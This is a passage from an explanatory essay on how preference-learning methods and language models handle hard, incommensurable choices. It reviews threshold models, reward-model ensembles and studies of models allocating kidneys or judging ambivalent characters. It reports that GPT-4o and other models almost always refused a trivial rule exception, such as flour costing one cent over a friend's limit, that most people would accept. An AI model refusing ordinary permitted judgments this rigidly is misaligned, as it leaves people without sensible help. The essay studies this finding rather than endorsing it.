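If the breakfasts came with the Barcelona trip, the totals would be 1.25 and 1.5, a lead of 9 per cent, and she would again be conflicted. The model can therefore represent someone who stays undecided whichever trip is improved, which a model with a fixed threshold could not. Flanigan and Si also prove that their model reduces to Bradley–Terry when both thresholds are zero and each priority alone is enough to judge every case.

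Other methods don't specify the exact rule in advance. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), the expert can answer that two alternatives are incomparable, and the system learns a function that predicts the probability of each answer from the alternatives' differences on each objective. Engineers then don't have to assume that indecision begins when one alternative's lead over the other is below some fixed percentage.

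Flanigan and Si's model still cannot represent indifference between options whose real advantages balance exactly, which is one of the answers that Wang cares about. In the model, "indifference" means that there is little evidence for either option, as in the choice between saving a sandwich and a plastic bag. The shopper who is indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven sees a real advantage in each bundle, so the model would classify the shopper as conflicted. It would then predict that a slightly riper orange would make no difference, when in fact it would settle the choice.

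### Priorities that leave no trace

A worked example shows why even the best threshold would not reveal how much weight Flanigan and Si's egalitarian gives to making sure nobody receives too little.

Suppose an egalitarian aid worker has two food parcels to distribute between Ana and Ben. She gives a score of 1 to either way of splitting the parcels and 0 to giving both to the same person. A researcher asks her who should get the first parcel, without saying who will get the second. She favours Ana by a full point if Ben will get the second parcel, and Ben by a full point if Ana will. If she treats the two possibilities alike, these preferences cancel, and her egalitarianism favours neither person.

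This is true whether egalitarianism is a minor concern of hers or almost her only one. Its weight is therefore not *identifiable*. Flanigan and Si prove that every weight that is at least zero and less than one fits even an unlimited number of answers of this kind equally well.

Suppose Ana is her sister, and she gives 90 per cent of her weight to egalitarianism and 10 per cent to helping her family. Egalitarianism gives her no reason to prefer either recipient in either question, so she leans towards Ana for each parcel. A standard learner would infer that she cares only about her family and give both parcels to Ana. By her own weights, this scores 0.10, whereas splitting the parcels scores 0.95.

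In less symmetrical cases, the priority does affect her choices, but a standard learner misinterprets the effect. Suppose she wants Ana to receive 55 per cent of the aid and Ben 45. Giving everything to Ben is the result furthest from her target, so preventing it matters slightly more to her than preventing Ana from getting everything. She will therefore lean towards Ana for each parcel. A standard learner infers from this that Ana should get both, though a split is much closer to her target.

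Allowing an "undecided" answer would not solve this. She might choose it because she doesn't know who will get the second parcel, and a learner would record a conflict between values that she does not feel. Asking about both parcels together would be better. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words and using those descriptions to interpret their comparisons. They have not tested this approach, and someone would first have to turn "nobody should receive too little" into a formula.

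### The simulated cost of forced answers

Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing between candidates to estimate how much harm forced answers do when priorities can be applied to each case separately. Each candidate had five features, scored from 0 to 1, and they drew 40 sets of true weights at random. A simulated person was conflicted when one candidate's lead was less than a quarter of the total evidence, and indifferent when the total evidence was below 0.25. The learning algorithm assumed a Bradley–Terry model and selected the comparison predicted to be most informative.

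Flanigan and Si gave simulated people one of three habits for answering when they were undecided but had to answer. The table shows how much worse the learner's choices among five candidates were under each habit. It gives average loss as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates, and worst-case loss as a share of the largest possible gap.

| What an undecided person does | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
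|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Goes by the most important feature that clearly favours one candidate | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate more like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned weights were wrong by 14 to 24 per cent of the maximum possible error, and the errors reflected how people made their choices. In 38 of the 40 runs, people who went by their most important feature appeared to care about it more than they actually did. In 35 of the 40, people who picked candidates like themselves appeared to value their own features.

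The average losses are small because even inaccurate weights usually lead to a good choice from five random candidates. A developer who only needs decent choices most of the time could perhaps accept these losses. The worst-case figures matter more for decisions like allocating kidneys, where many good allocations don't make up for one very bad one.

How undecided people choose when they have to affects what a learner infers from their choices, and they probably don't choose at random. The kidney survey suggested that many of them lean the same way, and a learner would misrepresent that lean as a considered preference.

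These losses also don't suit hard choices well. Flanigan and Si measure them against the candidate with the highest weighted sum, so there is a best candidate even when the simulated person is conflicted. They use the sum for convenience and say they aren't claiming that people most prefer the candidate that maximises it. The simulations show how well a learner recovers someone's weights, but a learner with perfect weights and no thresholds would still never predict that anyone is undecided.

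### What "undecided" adds

An "undecided" answer can be more informative than a choice. If the tourist has to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona and picks Lisbon, the learner finds out that she probably gives cost more than half the weight. Under a 20 per cent threshold, "undecided" means that the weight on cost is between 0.4 and 0.6, which leaves a fifth of all possible weights open instead of half.

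In Flanigan and Si's simulations, this made learning much faster. The next table shows the results when both thresholds were 0.4. The weight error is the sum of the errors on the five weights, with a maximum of 2.

| Method | Weight error after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from "undecided" answers | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Forces a choice, and people answer exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes | 0.16 | 1.2% |
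| Drops "undecided" answers | 0.34 | 1.8% |

The advantage over forced answers is the most surprising result, because the simulated people in that row had no bad habits. Dropping the "undecided" answers was even worse than forcing a choice, because those answers are not a random sample of the data and a learner that ignores them may never arrive at the right weights. Forced choices did better only when indecision was most widespread, because of the assumption that people could still give well-behaved answers to questions on which they were almost always undecided.

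Flanigan and Si found that the learner recovered the weights people place on each feature almost equally well whether people could report conflict and indifference separately or had to use one "undecided" answer for both. This helps survey designers, since many respondents would struggle to tell the two apart. But a system that has to refer conflicts to a doctor and settle indifference by tossing a coin must distinguish them, even if the distinction adds nothing to its estimate of the weights.

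The learner did nearly as well when it had to infer the thresholds from the answers, which matters because no developer would know them in advance. But the figures probably overstate how well the method would work with real people. The simulated respondents reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, and never claimed to be undecided to save effort. The learner was also given exactly the five features that mattered, and it chose its own questions, favouring a mixture of clear and undecided cases. Flanigan and Si caution that the benefit may be much smaller if the questions are random.

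### Why weighted sums and Pareto fronts fail

The learners discussed so far predict what a person would say. Wang focuses more on agents that pursue several objectives and act on the result, and considers the two standard ways to build them.

One method is to add up weighted scores. For example, the planner in a self-driving car gives each possible path a single score that combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then takes the path with the best score. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well in test scenarios. According to Wang, nobody claims that these weights represent a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

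A weighted sum can never show that two options are incommensurable, because a single score presupposes Completeness. If cost and architecture have equal weight, Lisbon and Barcelona both score 6.5 and the agent treats them as equal. Adding breakfasts to the Lisbon trip would then raise its score to 6.75, and the agent would prefer it. With any other weights, one of the trips scores higher even without the breakfasts.

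The other approach is to list the options on the Pareto front, those that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on another. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for sharing organs across the United States. They compared the policies on measures including total deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance. Some policies were worse than another on every measure, so the researchers could rule them out. They left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

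Lisbon and Barcelona would both be on the Pareto front, but this does not show that the choice between them is hard. In Wang's extreme example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would also both be on the front, because only the second option provides cake, yet the choice is easy. The shopper's two bundles of fruit would be on the front whether the shopper was indifferent between them or found them incommensurable. Wang accepts that the front is useful for ruling out bad options, but objects that no later step distinguishes hard choices from easy ones or from indifference.

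An agent's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that a choice is hard. Engineers measure this uncertainty by *entropy*, which is high when an agent spreads its probability evenly over its possible actions (such as 50–50) and low when it concentrates it on one (such as 10–90). Wang objects that an even split can also come from equality or from a lack of information. A hard choice can also produce an uneven split. In the Bradley–Terry example, the fit gave a 66–34 split to the two comparisons that the tourist found hard, which looks like a mild preference.

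### Reward models that must agree

Wang's own proposal applies Hájek and Rabinowicz's jury of permissible rankings to an agent. Each juror is a reward model that computes a weighted sum, with slightly different weights for each model. The agent prefers an option if every model scores it highest, and the choice is hard if the highest-scoring option differs between models.

Engineers call a group of models an *ensemble* and usually combine its members by voting or averaging. Wang instead requires the members to be unanimous. Combining them the usual way would defeat the purpose here, since averaging a model that gives cost a weight of 0.4 with one that gives it 0.6 produces a weighted sum with equal weights.

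Wang gives no numbers, but these two weights are enough to show how the agent would work. Barcelona keeps its scores of 5 and 8, while Lisbon improves.

| Lisbon's scores for cost and architecture | If cost has weight 0.4 | If cost has weight 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | Lisbon 6.2, Barcelona 6.8 | Lisbon 6.8, Barcelona 6.2 | Hard |
| 8.5 and 5 (free breakfasts) | Lisbon 6.4, Barcelona 6.8 | Lisbon 7.1, Barcelona 6.2 | Hard |
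| 10 and 5 (a very cheap trip) | Lisbon 7.0, Barcelona 6.8 | Lisbon 8.0, Barcelona 6.2 | Lisbon |

Both models also prefer Lisbon with breakfasts to plain Lisbon, so the agent makes all three judgements in the small improvement test. It remains undecided until Lisbon's cost score passes 9.5. It would also reach a decision about the Holocaust and the cake, because every remotely sensible weighting gives the same answer. This improves on both the weighted sum and the Pareto front. An optimiser can identify hard choices from its own scores, provided it has more than one set of them.

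Wang distinguishes the proposal from *robust optimisation*, a method for making decisions when a correct set of weights exists but is unknown. Wang's ensemble assumes that no set is correct, even when nothing is uncertain. The two can also behave differently. A common form of robust optimisation ranks each option by its worst score. This gives each option a single number, so the method fails the small improvement test just as a weighted sum does. For example, Lisbon and Barcelona tie because both have a worst score of 6.2, but adding breakfasts to Lisbon raises its worst score to 6.4, so it ranks higher.

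Engineers would have to take similar care over how they obtained the reward models. If they trained several models on different random samples of the same data, the models might disagree only because they had too little data about cheap trips. More data would remove that kind of disagreement, but it should not remove a disagreement between weights that are all permissible.

### Equal but different options

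According to Wang, the reward models will all rate two options as equal when they are "completely identical". But different options can also be equal, and the ensemble often misclassifies these. Suppose a second tourist would always trade one point of cost for one point of architecture. For him, Lisbon and Barcelona are equal, and adding free breakfasts to either would make him prefer it. The ensemble would classify the choice as hard both before and after the breakfasts were added.

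An agent could represent this tourist with a single model that gives both objectives equal weight. It would never classify a trade-off between cost and architecture as hard, which is correct for him but wrong for the first tourist. So the agent has to identify whose choice it is making before it can tell an equal pair from an incommensurable one.

The same person may have both kinds of pair. The first tourist can't compare savings with architecture, but she presumably doesn't care whether she saves €50 on the flight or €50 on the hotel. The ensemble can handle this if every model gives those two savings equal weight, even if that weight relative to Gaudí varies between models. Every model would then score a trip with the cheaper flight and a trip with the cheaper hotel equally. Wang doesn't discuss this possibility, which makes the proposal more flexible than it first seems. But someone has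 to find out which exchange rates are fixed for her. And if the engineers learned the weights from data, the two savings would rarely get exactly the same weight, so the agent would also need a rule for how close counts as equal.

### Choosing the range of weights

The verdicts depend heavily on the range of weights, and the choice of 0.4 and 0.6 was arbitrary. If the weight on cost could only be 0.45 or 0.55, Lisbon would win once its cost score passed about 8.7. If it could be 0.3 or 0.7, Lisbon would need a cost score above 12 to win. The scale stops at 10, so the agent would call the choice hard however cheap the trip was.

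Wang argues that it would be wrong to dictate that efficiency and fairness, for example, should count exactly 50:50. An exact range faces a similar objection. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the choice is hard if Lisbon scores 9.4 for cost and easy if it scores 9.6, but few people would recognise such a sharp boundary in their own values. The ensemble replaces one arbitrary number with two, although an error in them may do less harm, since a range that is slightly too wide only makes the agent stop too often.

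If a designer sets the range of weights, the agent treats as hard whatever the designer thought should be hard. The range can instead be learned from people, and Flanigan and Si's model offers a way to do this. In the ensemble with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, both models prefer Lisbon when its advantage on cost is more than 1.5 times Barcelona's advantage in architecture. With equal weights and a 20 per cent conflict threshold, Flanigan and Si's model prefers Lisbon under the same condition, because Lisbon's lead is then more than a fifth of the evidence. With two objectives, learning the conflict threshold therefore amounts to learning the range of weights, and in their simulations the learner could learn the threshold from "undecided" answers. With three or more objectives, the two rules can give different results.

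Benavoli and colleagues go further and learn the separate utilities. Their method lets a person keep both options instead of choosing one. They simulated someone with two hidden utilities who takes an option alone only if it is better on both. When one option had utilities of 9.47 and 3.05 and the other had 7.25 and 1.79, the simulated person took the first. When the other option instead had 9.10 and 8.88, the person kept both. From 100 such choices, the method recovered the shape of both utilities well enough to reproduce the choices, but it did not recover their scale.

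This shows that engineers don't have to write down the competing rankings in advance. But the method assumes that no two options have the same utility, so it would treat every decision to keep both as a sign of conflict. The second tourist, who keeps both trips because they are equally good, would again seem to face a hard choice.

Learning the range from people's answers also changes what the ensemble represents. On Hájek and Rabinowicz's account, the trips can be incommensurable even for someone who firmly prefers Lisbon. She would never answer "undecided", so a learner would infer a narrow range of weights for her and predict her choices correctly. An agent built to Wang's design should still classify her choice as hard, but it couldn't learn to do so from her comparisons.

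## What models trained on human answers do with hard choices

Language models rarely answer "undecided" to a moral dilemma, even when that option is offered. After fine-tuning on human answers, they use it fairly often. It is less clear whether they use it for the choices that people find hard, because few studies have been designed to test this.

### How language models allocate a kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) ran the most direct test. It gave nine language models the kinds of kidney-allocation questions that earlier researchers had put to people. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

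The first experiment used 14 pairs of patients, described by age, drinks per day and number of dependents, and each model answered every question 60 times. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the human majority, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They matched the majority less reliably on dependents; Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, favoured patients with fewer.

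The models' answers also varied much less than people's did. About 17 per cent of human answers went to the less popular patient in a pair. When a model answered the same question 60 times, between 0.2 and 6 per cent of its answers went to the patient it chose less often.

The 17 per cent may have firmly disagreed with the majority, so this doesn't show that the models failed to reproduce human hesitation. A model that gives the same answer 60 times resembles one person with a settled view. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would put its questions to a single system repeatedly, so the spread of that system's answers matters. That is a good reason to worry about a system that hides disagreement, but finding out whether a model can express indecision requires a different test.

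In another experiment, the models compared eight types of patient, each either young or old, a rare or a frequent drinker, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Both DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient. The 289 people in the original study usually did too, but they could favour an older patient if the younger one drank frequently and had had skin cancer. When two patients differ in age, a model that always puts age first doesn't have to weigh their other features, so the choice can't be hard for it.

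The models did worst on the questions that divided people. They closely matched human answers when one patient was better in every respect, where typically more than 90 per cent of people agreed. But on several pairs that earlier researchers had designed to be controversial, most models favoured the patient that most people had not chosen. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) similarly report that, across 1,618 real-life moral dilemmas, models reproduced human judgements only when people largely agreed.

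### Offering the models a coin

Dickerson and colleagues then added "flip a coin" as a third answer. People in the kidney survey by McElfresh and colleagues had chosen it about 30 per cent of the time, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less than people did.

The wording of the coin answer might have made the models less likely to choose it, so the researchers replaced it with four others: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or "I need more information". The models still rarely chose the third answer. The wording noticeably affected only some models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

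When the researchers removed the record of earlier questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro always asked for a coin flip on two pairs of patients who differed only in how much they drank. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 did so on one such pair. In these pairs, one patient drank less and the other had no competing advantage. Many people in the kidney survey also wanted a coin flip when two patients differed only slightly in how much they drank, so the models' answers may resemble human ones. But they would be false positives for an engineer looking for hard choices.

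Even a malfunctioning model can give coin answers. Raising a setting called the temperature makes a model's answers more random. When Dickerson and colleagues doubled it from its default, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave the coin answer almost every time. They also often produced gibberish, so the researchers repeated those questions until they got a clear answer.

### Fine-tuning on people's answers

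To see whether training would help, Dickerson and colleagues used the second survey by McElfresh and colleagues, in which 132 people each answered 40 kidney questions. They fine-tuned four open models on each person's first 30 answers, a total of 3,960, and tested them on the remaining ten. For comparison, they trained a small neural network and a decision tree on the same data alone. The table shows how often each model predicted a person's answer correctly.

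| Model | Two answers: before → after | Coin also allowed: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% → 69% | 41% → 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% → 74% | 46% → 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% → 77% | 45% → 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% → 72% | 41% → 56% |
| Small neural network | 77% | 67% |
| Decision tree | 78% | 64% |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, but no language model did noticeably better than the small network, which had not been trained on any text. This is unsurprising, since each kidney patient was described by just three numbers. A language model's general knowledge should be more useful for a case like that of Sartre's student.

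Before fine-tuning, none of the four models ever chose the coin. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60 per cent of their coin answers came on questions where the person had chosen a patient. They failed to choose the coin on more than 75 per cent of the questions where the person had chosen it. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the models express more indecision without fully teaching them when it is appropriate.

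This test may be too harsh. Each person saw a different random set of pairs, and the models had no information about whose answer they were predicting. Suppose 30 per cent of people would ask for a coin on any given pair, and a model also answers "coin" at random 30 per cent of the time. The model would give the right share of coin answers for every pair, but 70 per cent of them would come where the person had chosen a patient, and it would miss 70 per cent of the people who wanted a coin. These figures are close to those Dickerson and colleagues found. To test whether a model can predict when people are undecided, researchers need many people to answer the same question.

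A model could also predict answers better if it had more information about the person. The researchers fitted a separate small network to 20 answers from each person. These networks predicted 76 per cent of each person's other answers, compared with 67 per cent for the network trained on everyone together. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different numbers of answers. Part of the gain presumably comes from learning who uses the coin at all, since 26 of the 132 people never did.

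Including 20 of a person's answers in the prompt did not help language models as much. None of the eight models that Dickerson and colleagues tested this way correctly predicted more than 55 per cent of the person's other answers, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse with the examples than without them.

### What explanations add to labels

People can also explain their answers, and DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested whether these explanations are useful for training. They wrote ten scenarios in which someone must decide whether to make an exception to a rule. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has told you not to pay more than $10. Each scenario had six versions, and the flour versions differed in the price of the cheapest flour, from $10.01 to $25.

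The researchers asked 303 Americans to answer yes or no and give a reason. When the flour cost $10.01, 92 per cent said they would buy it, but GPT-4o and the other models in the study almost always refused. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one scenario at a time, using either 303 yes-or-no answers or 50 answers with reasons. The table shows the average gap between how often the model refused an exception and how often people did.

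| GPT-4o | Average gap from people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 42.7 |
| Fine-tuned on yes or no | 29.3 |
| Fine-tuned on answers with reasons | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on answers with reasons, tested on the nine other scenarios | 24.5 |

The last row is the best evidence so far that training on human answers can carry over to new kinds of case. To test whether the fine-tuned models had simply become more lenient everywhere, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues shuffled the six versions, for example comparing a model's answers about $25 flour with people's answers about $10.01 flour. The models' answers fitted people's better in the true order than in at least 99 per cent of the shuffled ones, so the models had learned something about which exceptions are minor.

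The advantage of reasons over labels is harder to interpret. OpenAI's platform rejected some of the training data, so the researchers could test labels on only four scenarios and reasons on five. The reasons may have taught the model what matters to people, as its new explanations suggest ("It's only a penny more"). But an answer of about 18 words also gives the model much more text to learn from than a one-word label. Training on the same reasons attached to the wrong answers would help separate these possibilities.

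These scenarios are not hard choices either, since hardly anyone is torn over a penny. People were more divided over a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, which 60 per cent would approve. But nobody could answer "neither", so the split may be between two groups who were each quite sure. The method could still be valuable for hard choices, because people's reasons can reveal a conflict that a label leaves out. Without her explanation, the kidney respondent who expected to lose sleep over her decision would look like anyone else who chose patient A.

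### Learning how people compare

Another approach is to learn a person's reasoning from their choices. In the kidney interviews, people described using shortcuts, such as caring whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built a model that first edits each feature, for instance by turning the number of dependents into a yes or no, and then combines the edited features into a choice. The model learns the edits from comparisons in which people had to pick one option.

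One test of the method used simulated people whose decision rules were known. One simulated person gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with dependents, and a point to each who had waited more than six years. This person then chose the patient with more points, with some random error. The method recovered both cut-offs, having any dependents and waiting more than six years, while a standard weighted sum could only show that more dependents and longer waits counted in a patient's favour.

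With real people, the gain in accuracy was tiny. On data from 55 participants in two studies, the new model correctly predicted 90 per cent of choices in each study, compared with 90 and 89 per cent for a weighted sum. Its main advantage was that it offered an account of how each person chose. For example, one participant appeared to consider extra years of life only when a patient had no dependents. That account may be right, but two models can predict the same choices in different ways, and Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test how well real users can interpret the models.

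The assumptions are a bigger problem for hard choices. One, *weak transitivity*, is that if we know how likely someone is to choose A over B and B over C, we can work out how likely they are to choose A over C. Cousins and colleagues prove that this assumption, together with some technical conditions, implies that every option has a single score and that the choice between two options depends only on the difference between their scores.

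As with the Bradley–Terry model, this rules out the pattern in the small improvement test. If someone chooses patient A over patient B half the time, the model predicts that she would choose A with an extra year of life over B as often as she would choose it over A without the extra year. It predicts this even if she is torn between A and B and the extra year makes little difference to her choice. The model can accurately represent how she simplifies the facts about each patient, but it treats her as if she found the patients equal. Cousins and colleagues say their assumptions describe an ideal process without cognitive biases, and do not claim that these assumptions define rationality. But if Wang is right that a perfectly rational person can face incommensurable options, being torn isn't a bias that an ideal model should leave out.

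### Recognising that someone is torn

Reading about a conflict might be easier for a language model than predicting one. In *CLASH*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested this with 345 high-stakes dilemmas from fields such as medicine, business and journalism. For each dilemma, they used GPT-4o to help write descriptions of a character's values. Some characters endorsed the considerations on both sides equally, while others felt pulled both ways but prioritised one. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" when asked whether the character would find a certain action acceptable.

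The table shows the results for four of the 14 models. Guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time.

| Model | Character endorses both sides equally ("ambiguous" is correct) | Character puts one side first ("yes" or "no" is correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 123B | 63% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 95% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 12% | 97% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek 3.1 did much worse than guessing on the ambivalent characters because they nearly always committed to an answer. GPT-5 scored 86 per cent overall, including the easier descriptions, so anyone who looked only at the average would miss this failure. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study scored 93 per cent overall on a sample of 50 dilemmas.

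GPT-5 did better when the description had the character start out firmly on one side and later come to endorse both equally. It correctly answered "ambiguous" for 60 per cent of these descriptions, more than twice its rate for characters who had been ambivalent all along. Sometimes a model's reasoning was more hesitant than its answer. In one example, Qwen3-32B wrote that the character might see an action as a necessary evil, then answered "no".

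A model that answered "yes" to this question might still have recognised the conflict. On Hájek and Rabinowicz's account, it is permissible to prefer either option in a hard choice, so a character who is torn could reasonably find the action acceptable. But three students who answered the same questions without knowing the intended answers agreed with one another almost perfectly, so people evidently understood "acceptable" as Lee and colleagues intended.

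A perfect score would not show that a model can identify hard choices, because "both sides equally" describes a tie at least as well as incommensurability, and the test doesn't check whether a small improvement to one side would decide the choice. The description also includes how the character weighs the two sides, whereas a model of human responses would have to predict which dilemmas leave people torn.

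### What a 50–50 output can mean

Other researchers look for indecision in the probabilities a model gives to its answers. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), an early example, covers 28 models and reports that most were highly uncertain about ambiguous moral scenarios, but that most models from OpenAI and Anthropic were confident even about these.

The usual measure is entropy. If a model gives one of two answers a probability of p, the entropy is

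H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when the model is split 50–50, about 0.47 when it is split 90–10, and zero when it is certain. Language models can have high entropy for reasons other than the equality and missing information that Wang mentions. In the kidney experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro split 48–52 between two 32-year-olds who were identical except that one had one dependent and the other had two. Its entropy was almost the maximum, although the patients had no competing advantages.

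Making one option slightly better can rule out some explanations for an even split. Suppose a model that must name a patient gives A and B 50 per cent each, and we then add a year to what A would gain. The table shows what the model should do if it has learned from different groups of people, or if it has not learned to use the patients' features.

| Source of the 50–50 split | Improved A against B | Improved A against plain A |
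|---|---|---|
| People consider A and B equal | Near 100% for improved A | Near 100% for improved A |
| People are torn or lack facts, and pick at random | Near 50% | Near 100% for improved A |
| Half the people firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B | Near 50% | Near 100% for improved A |
| The model ignores the relevant features | Near 50% | Near 50% |

The second and third rows are identical, so the probability of choosing A can't show whether individuals were torn or the group was divided. People who are torn may also lean the same way when they have to choose. In the kidney survey, those who wanted to flip a coin would apparently have chosen the majority patient about 71 per cent of the time. A model that learned this rate would have an entropy of 0.87 bits whether everyone found the choice hard or 71 per cent of people firmly preferred one patient.

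The result is different when a model can also answer "neither, and not equal". If nearly everyone gives that answer, an accurate model should give it a probability close to 100 per cent, which makes the entropy of its prediction close to zero. A model that is good at identifying hard choices should therefore classify them as hard with high probability. If it instead spreads its probability evenly over all the answers, it has failed to predict what people will say.

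Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, gave 32 open models dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. They made the models noisier with *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of a model's internal connections as it answers. At a dropout rate of 10 per cent, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to average human preferences and seven moved further away. This might seem to show that uncertainty itself makes models more human.

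But the total entropy that Kwon and colleagues measured combines the model's average uncertainty about each dilemma with *mutual information*, which reflects how much its answers differ from one dilemma to the next. Suppose a model assigns 100% probability to the first answer in half the dilemmas and to the second in the rest. Its average uncertainty is zero, but its total entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible with two answers.

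Dropout increased total entropy mainly by increasing mutual information, so the models' answers depended more on the dilemma, but their average uncertainty about each dilemma hardly changed. The models also had to choose one of two outcomes, and Kwon and colleagues compared the models with average human preferences, which can't show whether individual people were undecided. Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025) say in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* that relatively few researchers have examined how closely a model's uncertainty matches people's.

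### Three checks on the evidence

A model that has learned how people respond to hard choices should pass three checks. First, it should predict their answers in new kinds of scenario, such as choices between careers if it was trained on choices about who gets a kidney. Otherwise, it may have learned only when people want a coin flip to decide cases involving patients who drink. Second, when one option is made slightly better, the model's answers should change as people's do. Third, its errors should be no more common than we would expect from how often the same people change their own answers.

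| Study | New kinds of scenario | Small improvements | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickerson and colleagues | No, new pairs with the same three features | No | No |
| DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues | Yes, nine other scenarios | In part, six graded versions with only yes or no as answers | No, each person saw a scenario once |
| Cousins and colleagues | No, other choices by the same people | No | No |
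| Lee and colleagues | In part, varied dilemmas but no training on human answers | No | No, only agreement between people |
| Kwon and colleagues | No, variations on one dilemma | No | No |

The third check would change how we read the accuracy figures. Cousins and colleagues used data from Boerstler and colleagues, who found that people changed their answers to controversial kidney cases about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. If everyone were equally prone to slips, no model could predict more than about 90 to 95 per cent of those answers. Cousins and colleagues report 90 per cent accuracy on a set that also includes easier cases, so there is little room for improvement. Qwen's 66 per cent on questions with a coin looks much worse, but nobody has measured how often people in that experiment would ask for a coin again if given the same question.

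Researchers could run all three checks in one study. They could fine-tune a model on the labels from the kidney survey with follow-up questions, then test it on people's answers about careers and holidays. For each pair, they would improve each option in turn and check whether the model still predicted "neither" when people said it. They would also ask some of the same people again a few weeks later. If people choosing between two labels repeated their answer 80 per cent of the time, the best possible model would be right about 89 per cent of the time, so 85 per cent accuracy would be very good. If they repeated it 98 per cent of the time, the limit would be about 99 per cent, and the same model would fall well short. The study should also use newer models, since the latest ones in the studies described here date from 2025.

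## Predicting a choice and resolving one

Suppose a model passed all three checks and was as accurate as any predictor could be. Sartre's student describes his situation to it, and it correctly estimates that 60 per cent of students in his position stay with their mothers. It isn't obvious what he should do with that figure.

### What a forecast tells the student

A forecast can help someone who lacks facts. Chang imagines a career app that tells a person choosing between law and graphic design what percentage of similar people succeeded in each. Anyone who wants to succeed has a reason to care about those percentages. But the student's figure describes what other students chose, not how their choices turned out. In Wang's version of the case, the student already knows how each option would turn out for him.

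He could still treat the other students' choices as evidence about which option is better. The strength of that evidence depends on why the choice is hard. Suppose the epistemicists are right that one option is better, and each student independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing it. If 60 out of 100 students stay, that result is about 3,300 (1.5²⁰) times as likely if staying is better than if leaving is better, so the student would have a very good reason to stay.

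If the options are incommensurable, there was no better option for the 60 to find. They may have stayed because they were unusually close to their mothers, were afraid or had flipped a coin. He would learn something about those students from the figure, but he would still have to decide for himself what to care about.

A more personal forecast has the same limitation. If the model were also given his letters, it might put the chance that he will stay at 95 per cent. But he asked what he should do, and that forecast doesn't answer his question. It would also hardly justify his choice to comrades who wanted to know why he had not joined them.

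The forecast may even be accurate partly because students hear it. Suppose half of them would stay if they heard no forecast, but after hearing one, the share who stay is 45 per cent plus a quarter of the forecast figure. A forecast of 60 per cent would then be correct. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) describes a similar worry about film recommendations. A recommender can become more accurate by learning what viewers like, or by showing them the same kind of film until they like it. People facing a hard choice may be especially easy to influence in this way because they have no preference for the forecast to overcome.

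### When the choice changes the chooser

Villiger also discusses what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls *transformative choices*. A person cannot properly value the outcomes of such a choice until she has lived through them, and the experience may change what she values. Paul's best-known example is becoming a parent. The student's choice is probably transformative too, because he has never fought in a war and doing so might change what he cares about.

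If the student asks a veteran what fighting was like and the veteran rates it at 70, the student doesn't know what 70 would mean on his own scale. A temperature of 70 is equally uninformative until we know the scale, and converting between two unknown scales requires two shared points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. Villiger argues that no such points seem to exist for two people's utilities. Verbal ratings such as "liked" and "extremely liked" are easier to compare, though people may use the words differently.

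Some bioethicists have proposed software that would predict an incapacitated patient's wishes from personal data such as emails and social media posts. Villiger considers how a woman might use it to decide whether to become a parent. The software might count how many baby videos she watches, but predicting her values from that count requires a generalisation, such as that people who watch more of them value parenthood more. Villiger concludes that the predicted values belong to a group of similar people and are not the woman's own. That inference seems hasty, since evidence about other people can support a true conclusion about her. Villiger's stronger objection is that the prediction can't explain why she would value being a parent.

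If the student would approve of the war after fighting in it but doesn't now, he has to decide how much weight to give his later self. Villiger points out that this question is normative, so even a perfect forecast of how the student's values would change wouldn't answer it.

### Creating a reason by committing

Chang argues in *Hard Choices* that when the reasons we already have don't settle a choice, we can create a new reason. The student could commit himself to being a son who stays, and so give himself a *will-based reason* to stay. Chang contrasts this with *drifting*, in which a person intentionally takes an option without committing himself to anything about it.

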